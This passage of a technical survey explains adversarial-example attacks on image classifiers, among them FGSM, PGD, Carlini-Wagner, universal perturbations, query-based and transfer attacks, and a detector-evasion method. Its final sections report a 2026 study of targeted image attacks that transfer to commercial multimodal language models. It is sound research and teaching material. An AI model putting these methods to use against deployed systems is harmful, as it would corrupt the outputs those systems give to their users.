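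They placed the patch at random in 400 test images and measured success separately for each patch size. As a control, they inserted an ordinary picture of a toaster, which was far less effective at the same size. The control is needed because "toaster" would be a reasonable answer for a photograph that contains a large toaster. Random placement also makes the results harder to interpret, since a large patch can cover the object that the photograph's label describes.

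To disguise a patch, Brown and colleagues suggest limiting its pixel values as well as its area, by keeping every pixel within ε of a chosen picture so that the patch looks like that picture. A printed patch had a weaker effect on a phone app that they had not used when searching for the patch, and only when it filled a large part of the image.

### Road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier gave the attackers' chosen label in 100% of images taken in the laboratory and 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving vehicle. These figures measure how often a classifier misread images of one sign; they do not show that a car would miss it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial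 sign-reading system in real driving conditions.

Attacks were much less successful in later tests on several cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented in February 2025, tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four commercial car models. They developed the changes on public machine-learning models, without access to the cars' software. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, public model and car, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

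Poor reproduction of the attacks is an unlikely explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated three of them under the original conditions, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. Two closely matched their published success rates, and the third exceeded its published rate.

They suspect that the cars' memory is a major factor. Once these systems detect a sign, they remember it until the car has passed. An attack meant to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If it succeeds with probability 0.9 at each of 20 independent moments, its chance of hiding the sign throughout is only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Successive video frames are not independent, so the real figure could be higher, but a success rate per frame can still be very misleading. They calculate that accounting for memory reduces the success rates of some attacks from a published 50% to 90%, roughly,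 to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker has full knowledge of the model.

The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough. If the chance of a false detection were 0.1 at each of 20 independent moments, the car would detect the fake sign at least once about 88% of the time.

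## Crafting inputs with full knowledge of the model

A white-box attacker has the model itself, unlike the researchers who tested altered road signs on commercial cars without access to the cars' software. The attacker can therefore compute how the model's output responds to a small change in each input value. For a neural network, this takes one forward pass to compute the output and one backward pass to compute the gradient for all the input values at once. The attacks below differ mainly in how they use such gradients to find a small change that causes an error.

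### A linear classifier by hand

Take a classifier with four input values between 0 and 1. It computes the score

g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ − 0.4

and answers "yes" if the score is above zero and "no" otherwise. The input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) scores 0.6, so the answer is "yes". The gradient of g is the list of weights, (2, −1, 3, −2), and it is the same for every input.

Suppose the attacker may change each value by at most 0.1. The best attack moves every value by the full 0.1 against the sign of its weight, which lowers x₁ and x₃ and raises x₂ and x₄. The new input, (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6), has a score of −0.2, so the answer flips to "no". Of the 16 ways to move every value up or down by 0.1, only two change the answer, so random changes of this size would usually fail.

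The attacker can also ask for the smallest change that flips the answer. The score has to fall by 0.6, and the cheapest way to achieve this depends on the measure of size:

| Measure | Smallest change | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.6 / (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.075 | every value, by the same amount |
| L2 | 0.6 / √(4 + 1 + 9 + 4) ≈ 0.141 | every value, in proportion to its weight |
| L1 | 0.6 / 3 = 0.2 | only x₃, from 0.5 to 0.3 |

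Under L1, all of the change goes into x₃ because a unit of change there lowers the score the most. Changing only x₂ would not work, since x₂ would have to rise to 1.1, outside the valid range.

A neural network's gradient changes with the input, so for a network these formulas are only approximations, and they become less accurate further from the starting input.

### The first search for a smallest change

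Szegedy and colleagues wanted the shortest perturbation r for which the model gives a chosen label l. Gradient methods can't use the condition f(x + r) = l directly, because a tiny change in r usually leaves the label exactly as it was and so gives no hint of which way to go. They therefore replaced the condition with a penalty:

minimise c · |r| + L(x + r, l), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

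Here L is the loss for the label l, and the constant c sets the price of making the perturbation larger. The search has four steps:

1. Choose a value of c.
2. Find the best r for that c with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses successive gradients to estimate how the function curves.
3. Check whether the model now answers l.
4. Try other values of c and keep the smallest successful perturbation.

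The paper describes this as a search for the minimum c that succeeds. But c multiplies the size of the perturbation here, so the smallest perturbation should come from the largest c that succeeds.

The method would find the true minimum if the loss were convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), but a neural network's loss is not convex, so the result is an approximation. The method is also slow, because each value of c requires a separate search. Goodfellow and colleagues mention this slowness as one reason early researchers found it hard to experiment with training on adversarial examples.

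### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the search to a single step:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

This method, which produced the altered panda image, moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss for the correct label y. Implementations normally also clip the result to the valid range. On the linear classifier above, with ε = 0.1, the method gives exactly the input (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6).

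The formula comes from treating the loss as a linear function near x. Goodfellow and colleagues show that for logistic regression, a classifier that turns a linear score into a probability, the formula gives the most damaging change within an L∞ budget. For a deep network, it gives only a guess at that change, but in 2014, with a budget of 0.25 on MNIST digits, it made a maxout network (a type of deep network) misclassify 89.4% of the images, at an average confidence of 97.6%.

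The guess fails when the loss curves within the budget. Suppose a model errs when one value is raised by between 0.02 and 0.06, but not when it is raised by more. The method succeeds with a budget of 0.05, but with a budget of 0.1 it raises the value by the full 0.1 and fails, even though the smaller changes that cause errors are still permitted. Carlini and Wagner point out that the method was meant to be fast, not to find the closest adversarial example.

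### Projected gradient descent

The natural remedy is to take many small steps and compute a new gradient after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues use, applies the rule

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y))),

where k counts the steps, α is the step size and Π is the projection onto the allowed set S(x). The full procedure is:

1. Start at a random point in the allowed set.
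2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the result is outside the allowed set, replace it with the nearest point inside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Restart from other random points. The attack succeeds if any of the runs finds an error.

Under an L∞ budget, projection clips each value to within ε of its original and to the valid range. Under an L2 budget, it scales any perturbation longer than ε down to length ε, and the valid range must be handled separately. On the linear classifier, with a budget of 0.1, steps of 0.04 and a start at the original input, x₁ moves from 0.5 to 0.46 and then 0.42. The third step would take it to 0.38, so projection puts it back at 0.40. The search ends where the single step ended because the gradient never changed. On a network the gradient does change,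 so later steps can correct earlier ones.

Without the random start and the restarts, this is essentially the iterative gradient sign method that Kurakin and colleagues proposed in 2016. The random start helps because a search can get stuck at a local maximum, where every small move lowers the loss even though the loss is higher elsewhere in the allowed set. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) says the purpose of restarts is to avoid local maxima. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against models trained to be robust. Its attack looks for the smallest change, and each restart begins at half the size of the best perturbation so far.

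Mądry and colleagues measured the effect of steps and restarts on an MNIST network that they had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel:

| Attack at a budget of 0.3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| Fast gradient sign | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

The single step lowered the network's accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, and the most thorough search lowered it by 9.5. Longer runs may have done better partly because the standard attack had too few steps to recover from an unlucky random start. It used steps of 0.01, so in 40 steps a pixel could move by at most 0.4. That is enough to get from the original value to the edge of the budget, but not from one edge to the other, a distance of 0.6.

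On CIFAR-10, at the usual budget of 8/255, a similarly trained network was 56.1% accurate against the single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

Mądry and colleagues also claimed that PGD is in effect the strongest attack that uses only gradients. They ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at points far apart, but the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks wouldn't find much better points. These results are decent evidence about the loss, but near the decision boundary a slightly higher loss can turn a right answer into a wrong one. In their own table, going from one start to twenty lowered accuracy by nearly three points.

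### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned in 2016 to the search for the smallest change and improved nearly every part of it. Their main improvement was a different loss. It uses logits, the raw class scores before the classifier rescales them into probabilities. Write Z(x')ᵢ for the logit of class i and t for the target label. The L2 version of the attack solves

minimise ‖x' − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x'),

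where ℓ(x') = max( [largest Z(x')ᵢ among classes i ≠ t] − Z(x')ₜ, −κ ).

The difference inside ℓ is the margin by which the target's logit falls below the highest other logit. Suppose a picture has logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "horse". If the target is "dog", the margin is 5 − 3 = 2, and the attack has to bring it down to zero. The constant κ sets how far the target must then lead before the loss stops falling. With κ = 0, the loss stops falling as soon as "dog" ties with "cat", and the attack then works only on making the change smaller. With κ = 2, the loss keeps falling until "dog" leads by 2. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call the results with κ = 0 low-confidence adversarial examples and those with a larger κ high-confidence ones.

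The linear classifier shows what c does. With its score as the margin and κ = 0, the attack minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(g(x + δ), 0). If c is 0.05, the best solution lowers the score only to 0.15, and the classifier still outputs "yes". At c = 1/15, or about 0.067, the score reaches zero and the L2 size of the change is 0.141, the minimum from the table. Raising c further does not change the best solution, because the penalty is already zero there.

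In a network, setting c too high makes the search end further from the original input than necessary, because the first steps reduce the margin as fast as possible with little regard for distance. In a test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes. Here c multiplies the loss rather than the size of the change, so Carlini and Wagner use a modified binary search to look for the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, the result was within 5% of the best solution they found with any c.

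Computing the loss from logits instead of probabilities can make an attack much more reliable. Carlini and Wagner tried seven losses on 1,000 MNIST cases. With randomly chosen targets, the margin between logits succeeded every time, while the same margin between probabilities succeeded in only 44% of cases. The target's probability is almost zero near the original image and hardly responds to small changes there, but it responds strongly near the boundary. They measured a gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the start and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. Because the slope varies by a factor of about half a million, no single value of c can balance the loss against distance throughout the search.

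The attack's best-known success, against a defence called defensive distillation, also depends on its use of logits. The defender trains one network, then trains a second on the first one's class probabilities, with a setting that makes the second network's logits about 100 times larger in use. The probabilities are then so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and a search that follows this gradient makes no progress. The defence had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the attack on logits succeeded on every image. Carlini and Wagner say it performed only slightly worse than on ordinary networks, though on CIFAR-10 the average L2 size of the alterations for random targets rose from 0.33 to 0.60.

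The remaining parts deal with practical problems. Clipping the pixel values to the valid range after every step can upset optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner instead write each value as

x'ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

and search over w, which can be any number. Since tanh is always between −1 and 1, the pixel is always valid. They search with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each value separately. Other optimisers found equally good solutions but took longer. To avoid local minima they also start from several random points near the image.

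The L0 distance has no useful gradient, so the L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly. After each run, it restores the pixel that contributed least and keeps it fixed. It stops when the L2 attack can no longer succeed by changing only the remaining pixels. The L∞ distance depends only on the largest change to any pixel. If two pixels have changed by nearly the same amount, gradient descent alternates between them, reducing one change while the other grows, and makes no progress. The L∞ attack therefore penalises every change above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by a tenth each time the search gets all the changes below it.

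An attacker with full knowledge can attack a detector in the same way, such as a second network that labels inputs as natural or adversarial. Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra class, "adversarial", whose logit is the highest whenever the detector flags the input. They then ran the ordinary attack on this function, targeting a normal class. On MNIST, the attack fooled both networks every time, with an average L2 change of 2.31, compared with 2.05 for the classifier alone.

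### Aiming at a chosen label

To aim the fast gradient sign method at a label t, the attacker makes two changes to the formula:

x' = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t)).

For a targeted attack, the loss is computed for the target label instead of the correct one, and the plus sign becomes a minus because the attacker wants that loss to fall. PGD changes in the same way. The Carlini-Wagner attack is already targeted, and an untargeted version would use the margin by which the correct class leads its strongest rival.

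Targeted attacks are harder because fewer inputs count as a success. In the example with logits of 5, 3 and 1, an untargeted attack succeeds once any other class's logit exceeds that of "cat", and "dog" is the closest. An attack aimed at "horse" must raise the logit for "horse" above both of the others. The smallest targeted change is never smaller than the smallest untargeted one, and the two are equal only if the attacker targets the class that is easiest to reach.

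The difficulty therefore depends on the target. Carlini and Wagner report three choices:

- a random wrong class (the "average case")
- the easiest wrong class, found by attacking all of them (the "best case" for the attacker)
- the hardest wrong class, found in the same way (the "worst case")

On ImageNet they tried only 100 randomly chosen classes for each image. Their results for Inception v3, an undefended network, are from 2016 and are of little use for judging current models, but they show the effect of the target clearly. Each cell gives the average size of the successful changes and the success rate. In the L0 row, size is the number of pixels changed. The last column is labelled "least likely" in their table.

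| Attack | Untargeted | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 48 (100%) | 410 (100%) | 5,200 (100%) |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.32 (100%) | 0.96 (100%) | 2.22 (100%) |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |
| Iterative gradient sign, L∞ | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
| Fast gradient sign, L∞ | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | none (0%) |

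The hardest target class required about seven times as much L2 change as an untargeted attack, and changes to more than 100 times as many pixels. The fast gradient sign method made the network err on every image but almost never reached a chosen class, even when Carlini and Wagner tried many step lengths. The method moves along a single straight line from the image, which is likely to cross into some wrong class but unlikely to pass through a particular one out of 999. Taking several steps almost entirely solved this problem.

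The three L∞ attacks differ only on the harder targets. They look equally good in the untargeted column mostly because 0.004 is 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit image can record, so they could hardly do better.

Images that the network already gets wrong need no change for the easiest target, so including them lowers the average change. Carlini and Wagner avoided this on ImageNet by using only images that the network classified correctly. But on CIFAR-10 they used the first 1,000 test images and a network that was 80% accurate, so their average of 0.17 for the easiest target probably includes many zeros. If a fifth of the images needed no change, the average for the rest would be about 0.21.

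Aiming at particular wrong labels can work well even when any error would do. The direction that initially lowers the correct class's score fastest may not lead to the nearest decision boundary, and trying several targets explores other directions. Mądry and colleagues also ran a targeted attack with 40 steps and one start on the MNIST network in the PGD table. It reduced accuracy to 92.7%, compared with 93.2% for the untargeted attack of the same length.

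### One change for many inputs

Each perturbation so far was made for one input. A universal perturbation is a single change that causes errors on most inputs. A linear classifier illustrates how this could work. In the example, subtracting 0.1 · sign(w), where w is the list of weights, lowers the score of any input by 0.8, as long as no value leaves the valid range. This flips every "yes" with a score of up to 0.8, but only pushes a "no" further from the boundary.

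It is much less obvious that one change should work on a deep network with 1,000 classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a change v that satisfies two conditions:

‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ, and f(x + v) ≠ f(x) for at least a share 1 − δ of natural images x.

Here ξ is the budget and δ is the share of images on which v may fail. They build v up from a set of sample images:

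1. Begin with v = 0.
2. Take the next image. If adding v already changes its label, skip it.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that takes the image, with v added, across the decision boundary.
4. Add this extra change to v, and project v back onto the budget.
5. Go through the images again and again until v changes the labels of a large enough share of them.

Several passes may be needed because an addition made for one image can undo the effect on another. Step 3 uses DeepFool, an attack that treats the network as linear at the current point, computes the smallest L2 change as in the table for the linear classifier, applies it, and repeats until the label changes.

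They computed v from 10,000 ImageNet training images, with an L∞ budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, and tested it on the 50,000 validation images. Adding v changed the predicted label for 77.8% to 93.7% of them, depending on which of six networks they attacked. Even when computed from only 500 images, about one for every two classes, v changed the label GoogLeNet gave to more than 30% of the validation images.

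Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count every image whose label changes, including images the network already misclassified, so these rates are not attack success rates in the sense used earlier.

On GoogLeNet, the universal perturbation moved most images into a few "dominant" labels, which the algorithm had not chosen in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images, so a push in one direction often ends in one of them. They also found more than one universal perturbation. When they shuffled the sample images and ran the algorithm again, the new pattern looked similar to the first, but the two were nearly perpendicular as vectors.

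Training against known universal perturbations helped only a little. One network, VGG-F, was trained further on images, with a universal perturbation from a pool of ten added half the time. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network still changed its label for 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before the retraining.

With a universal perturbation, one change that works on many images, an attacker does all the computation beforehand and can then alter a new image with one addition and no access to the model. The change is larger than a perturbation made for one image, which can exploit the details of that image.

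### Which methods rank best

The fast gradient sign method and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, while DeepFool and the methods of Szegedy and colleagues and of Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest change that causes an error. A fixed-budget attack can change the input more than necessary. With a budget of 0.1, the fast gradient sign method moves each value of the linear classifier's input by the full 0.1, although 0.075 would have been enough.

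In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) use ten runs of a fixed-budget attack to search for small changes. For L∞ attacks, they start with a budget of 1/255. If the first run fails, they double the budget until the attack succeeds; if it succeeds, they halve the budget until the attack fails. They then narrow the range by binary search. For the linear classifier, the attack would fail at 16/255 and succeed at 32/255 on the sixth run. The other four runs would narrow the answer to an interval 1/255 wide.

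This lets them compare both kinds of attack on the same scale. Their score is 100% for an attack that always finds the smallest change that any of the tested attacks found. They tested 102 implementations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. In their 2025 summary of the results, Cinà and colleagues name four attacks that consistently did best: σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD. The leaders under each measure were:

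| Measure | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | σ-zero |
| L1 | PDPGD | APGD, L1 version |
| L2 | DDN | DDN |
| L∞ | APGD, targeted version | APGD, targeted version |

APGD is a version of PGD that adapts its step size. Its targeted version aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. DDN adjusts the direction and the size of the change separately. Some attacks score almost the same. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, for instance, DDN and APGD both scored 92.9%.

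The older attacks did worse. On CIFAR-10, under L∞, the fast gradient sign method scored 62.9% and the Carlini-Wagner attack 62.5%. The comparison is a little unfair to Carlini-Wagner, because most implementations take 10,000 steps for each value of c, and the limit of 2,000 passes allowed only a fraction of that. The ranking is a good guide for someone with limited computing time, but it doesn't show which attack would do best without a limit. It also covers only untargeted attacks, and an attack that finds the nearest error quickly may be worse at producing a chosen label.

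Nearly all the leading attacks set the length of each step independently of the size of the gradient, as the sign in PGD does, so a very small gradient doesn't stall the search. None of the first-place attacks keeps its step size fixed. Large early steps make fast progress, and smaller later ones let the search settle close to the boundary. No attack scored 100%, which Cinà and colleagues take as a reason to combine several attacks, as AutoAttack does.

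## Crafting inputs through queries or a substitute model

A black-box attacker cannot compute a gradient directly, but can learn about the model from the scores or labels it returns. An attacker who can make only a few queries can craft the input on a different model and hope that it also causes the hidden model to err.

### Estimating a gradient from returned scores

The simplest way to estimate a gradient is to change one input value slightly and see how the score responds. Moving each value up and then down takes two queries per value. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a single gradient costs

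2 × 3,072 = 6,144 queries,

and 20 steps of PGD would cost 122,880. For an ImageNet picture of 299 × 299 pixels, one gradient costs 536,406 queries.

An attacker can instead change all the values at once in a random direction u. The attacker sends x + σu and x − σu, where σ is a small number, and divides the difference between the two scores by 2σ. This gives the slope of the score along u. Multiplying u by the slope gives a crude estimate of the gradient, and averaging over several directions improves it.

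An attacker who cannot see the gradient (2, −1, 3, −2) of the previous section's linear classifier can estimate it from the slopes along random directions. The slope is 6 along (1, 1, 1, −1) and 2 along (1, −1, −1, −1). Multiplying each direction by its slope and averaging gives (4, 2, 2, −4), which has three of the four signs right. Moving every value by 0.1 against these signs lowers the score from 0.6 to zero, just enough for the answer "no". This took four queries instead of eight, though other random directions could have given a worse estimate.

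The saving is much greater for real images. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used 50 queries per estimate, in 25 opposite pairs. At that rate, 20 steps on a CIFAR-10 picture take 1,000 queries. The estimates are poor. For a picture with 3,072 values, 25 random directions typically give an estimate about 85 degrees from the true gradient, and an estimate at 90 degrees would be useless. But a small step in the estimated direction still tends to help, and the errors of successive steps partly cancel. The attack needs more steps than PGD with exact gradients, so the real saving is smaller than the number of queries per step suggests.

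The number of queries is still large. Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with a perturbation limit of 0.05 and a random target class for each image. The median successful attack took 11,550 queries, about a forty-sixth of the number needed to estimate one gradient by changing one input value at a time.

They also tested attackers who see less:

| What the model returns | Images tried | Success rate | Median queries |
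|---|---|---|---|
| Class scores | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

If the model returns only its top label and score, the attacker can't see the target class's score unless that class ranks first. The search therefore begins with a picture of the target class, then alternates between moving the picture closer to the original input and raising the target's score. For models that return no scores, Ilyas and colleagues made a substitute score by adding random noise to the picture 50 times and counting how often the model still returned the target label. Each of the 50 points in a gradient estimate then needs 50 queries, or 2,500 in total, which explains most of the increase in queries.

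### Searching at random

Scores also allow a search that never estimates a gradient. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, change one square of the picture at a time:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly raising or lowering each colour by the full budget ε.
2. Choose a square at random, and set each colour inside it to the top or the bottom of its permitted range.
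3. Query the model. Keep the change if it reduces the correct class's lead over its strongest rival, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

Square changes work well against networks that begin by passing small square filters over the picture, because a uniform block can change every pixel that a filter covers. On ResNet-50, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares and 339 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels.

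With a budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image, the attack almost never failed on three ordinary ImageNet networks:

| Network | Failure rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

A median of one query means the stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half the images. These attacks were untargeted, so their query counts are not comparable with the 11,550 queries for a chosen label.

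The query counts cover only successful attacks, so they should be read alongside failure rates. Otherwise, an attack that fails on hard images can look more efficient than it is. Under an L2 budget on Inception v3, a rival method, SimBA, averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of images and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images where both of them and a third attack succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

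Random search can beat attacks that use the gradient. On the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained, their most thorough PGD search left 89.3% accuracy, while Square Attack, which uses random search, left 88.25% with 50 restarts. The gap was far wider when Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the same network under an L2 budget of 2.0, which it had not been trained to resist. PGD with 100 restarts left 59.8% accuracy, and a single run of Square Attack left 16.7%. The network's gradients were a poor guide in that test, so a defence that only makes gradients less useful would not stop Square Attack.

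### When only the label comes back

An attacker who sees only labels has a harder problem, because most small changes to the original input don't change its label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which therefore starts from a different image that already gets the wanted label.

In their example, the starting input is a photograph of a tiger cat and the target is "dalmatian". The attack begins from a photograph of a dalmatian, which the network labels correctly. This initial point is not an error and it is not the starting input. The cat remains the starting input, and the attack measures every distance from it. (In an untargeted attack, the initial point can be random noise, as long as the model gives it a different label from the starting input's.)

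The search then walks from the dalmatian towards the cat:

1. Take a small random step sideways, at the same distance from the cat.
2. If the label is still "dalmatian", take a small step towards the cat.
3. Keep the new image if it is also labelled "dalmatian", and go back otherwise.
4. Adjust the step sizes so that roughly half the sideways steps keep the label, and repeat.

After about 10,000 queries, the image clearly showed a cat and no trace of a dog, but the network still labelled it "dalmatian", which had been correct earlier in the attack. Since the attack always has an image with the wanted label, its success rate is informative only for a stated distance and number of queries.

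The attack is slow but finds small changes. On ResNet-50 it used about 1.2 million queries per image, while the Carlini-Wagner attack used 16,000 forward passes and 16,000 backward passes. Its median change was smaller than the Carlini-Wagner attack's and slightly larger than DeepFool's.

Using only labels can help an attacker against some defences. Defensive distillation inflates the logits until the usual gradient vanishes, but multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest, so the label stays the same. Brendel and colleagues' label-only attack still worked on distilled networks, though the typical change was about 8% longer on MNIST and 50% longer on CIFAR-10 than on undistilled networks.

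The Boundary Attack discards the model's reply whenever it rejects a step. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses those replies too. From a point on the decision boundary, it queries the model on many copies, each shifted slightly in a random direction. It adds the directions that keep the wanted label, subtracts those that lose it, and takes the average as an estimate of the gradient's direction. After a step in that direction, it finds the boundary again by a binary search along the line to the original input. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length.

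The estimate works only close to the boundary. Further away, all the copies get the same label, so the average of the directions is noise.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* reports needing significantly fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes it as better than the Boundary Attack in success rate and median size of change. *ADBA* (2024) reports beating four leading label-only attacks on six ImageNet networks. It tests pairs of directions at the same distance to find which one reaches the boundary sooner, without measuring the exact distance to the boundary in either direction.

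### Query budgets

According to Chen and colleagues, the number of queries matters in practice because online services limit how fast users can send them, charge for each one, and may treat a burst of similar images as fraud. One commercial vision service allowed 1,800 requests per minute in 2019. At that rate, the score-based attack's 11,550 queries would take under seven minutes, and the label-only attack's 2.7 million would take 25 hours. At $2.40 per 1,000 queries, a price Ilyas and colleagues quote for another service, the attacks would cost about $28 and $6,480 per image.

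A limit of a few thousand queries rules out some attacks but leaves others practical. The limit has to cover all of an attacker's accounts together, since the attacker could otherwise divide the queries among them. During a long attack, the provider may also change the model without announcing it.

### Crafting on a substitute

The attacker can use any white-box method on a substitute model and send only the finished input to the hidden model. To get a substitute, the attacker can train one on the hidden model's outputs. Papernot and colleagues did this with synthetic inputs, and Brendel and colleagues noted in 2017 that it worked for simple images such as digits but that nobody had shown it working for more varied photographs. The attacker can also use a public model that does a similar task.

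In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested how well attacks transfer between five public ImageNet networks. They used 100 images that all five classified correctly. After an untargeted attack on one network, the others misclassified between 61% and 95% of the altered images, depending on the pair.

However, the changes were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 on the 0 to 255 scale, nearly three times the maximum allowed by a budget of 8/255. Changes with a root-mean-square size below 2 fooled the network they were made for but did not transfer well.

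Chosen labels were a different matter. With the methods that existed in 2016, a targeted image almost never got the target label from another network. An untargeted attack only has to push the image out of the correct class. Liu and colleagues found that the networks' decision boundaries lined up well, so an image that left the correct class in one network was likely to leave it in another. A targeted image has to end up in one particular class in a network that the attacker has never seen. The networks' gradients were almost at right angles to each other, so following one network's gradient towards a target was probably little help in reaching it in another. (The section on why adversarial examples exist covers theories of transfer.)

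They addressed this by attacking several networks at once, because a change that produces the target label in all of them is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. A large proportion of targeted images then transferred between the public networks, but fewer transferred to a commercial classifier with unknown training data and a different list of labels. Ilyas and colleagues put the share that transferred to the commercial classifier at 18%.

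### Transfer to commercial models in 2026

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, May 2026) tested targeted transfer on multimodal language models, which accept pictures and reply in text. These models have no fixed list of labels, so the attack takes its target from a second picture. It changes the starting picture until three public image encoders represent it much as they represent the target picture. All three encoders are versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The attack also smooths the gradient at each step to remove fine patterns that may be specific to the public encoders.

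To judge success, they ask the commercial model to describe the altered picture and the target picture. GPT-4o, another language model, rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. An attack succeeds if the rating is above 0.5. On the scale given to GPT-4o, ratings from 0.5 to 0.7 mean the same subject with a different perspective or missing details.

In a pilot with 100 pairs of pictures, they varied the L∞ budget and averaged the success rate over GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash:

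| Budget | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% |
| 8/255 | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% |

With 100 pairs, the 60% figure is uncertain by 6 to 10 points, depending on how often the three models fail on the same pictures. The differences between budgets are much larger.

The 80% result used a budget of 32/255, which lets every value change by about an eighth of its full range, four times the usual 8/255. Yuan and colleagues place this far above the conventional limit for imperceptible changes, so the result should not count as evidence of an invisible attack. Even the study's default of 16/255 is generous. The 28.3% result at 8/255 is more useful for comparison with other work on small changes.

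The success rate also depends heavily on the threshold for similarity. On the full set of 1,000 pairs at 16/255, the average over the three models was:

| Rating required | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| above 0.3 | 85% |
| above 0.5 | 57% |
| above 0.7 | 39% |
| above 0.9 | 7% |

The attack thus often gets the target picture's main subject into the description, but rarely produces the description that the target picture would get. Under the rating instructions, GPT-4o should not penalise extra information that doesn't contradict the target, so a description that mentions both pictures' subjects might pass. Chance matches seem rare, since four older attacks scored 0% on these three models in the same test, with the first 100 pairs.

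The attack's success rate varied widely between models. At the 0.5 threshold, it succeeded on 44.5% of pairs against GPT-5.4, 50.8% against Gemini 3 Flash and 76.8% against Claude Opus 4.6. Versions of the three models that reason at length before answering were about as vulnerable, probably because the attack corrupts the information the model extracts from the picture before reasoning begins.

As in 2016, attacks succeeded much more often when crafted against several models at once. With one public encoder instead of three, success fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 14% on Gemini 3 Flash and 23% on Claude Opus 4.6. Slightly blurring the altered pictures before giving them to the models reduced success to 3%, 22% and 29%, respectively. But an attacker who expected the blur could include it in the search, as Athalye and colleagues did with angle and lighting.

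## Checking that a change stayed within its limit

An attack succeeds only if the model makes the intended error and the altered input is in the allowed set S(x). Attack programs usually report both, but a mistake in the units or in how the program saves its output can make the report wrong. A change record contains the inputs and the rules and settings behind the claim. If the attacker kept one, another person can check the attack without trusting the program that ran it.

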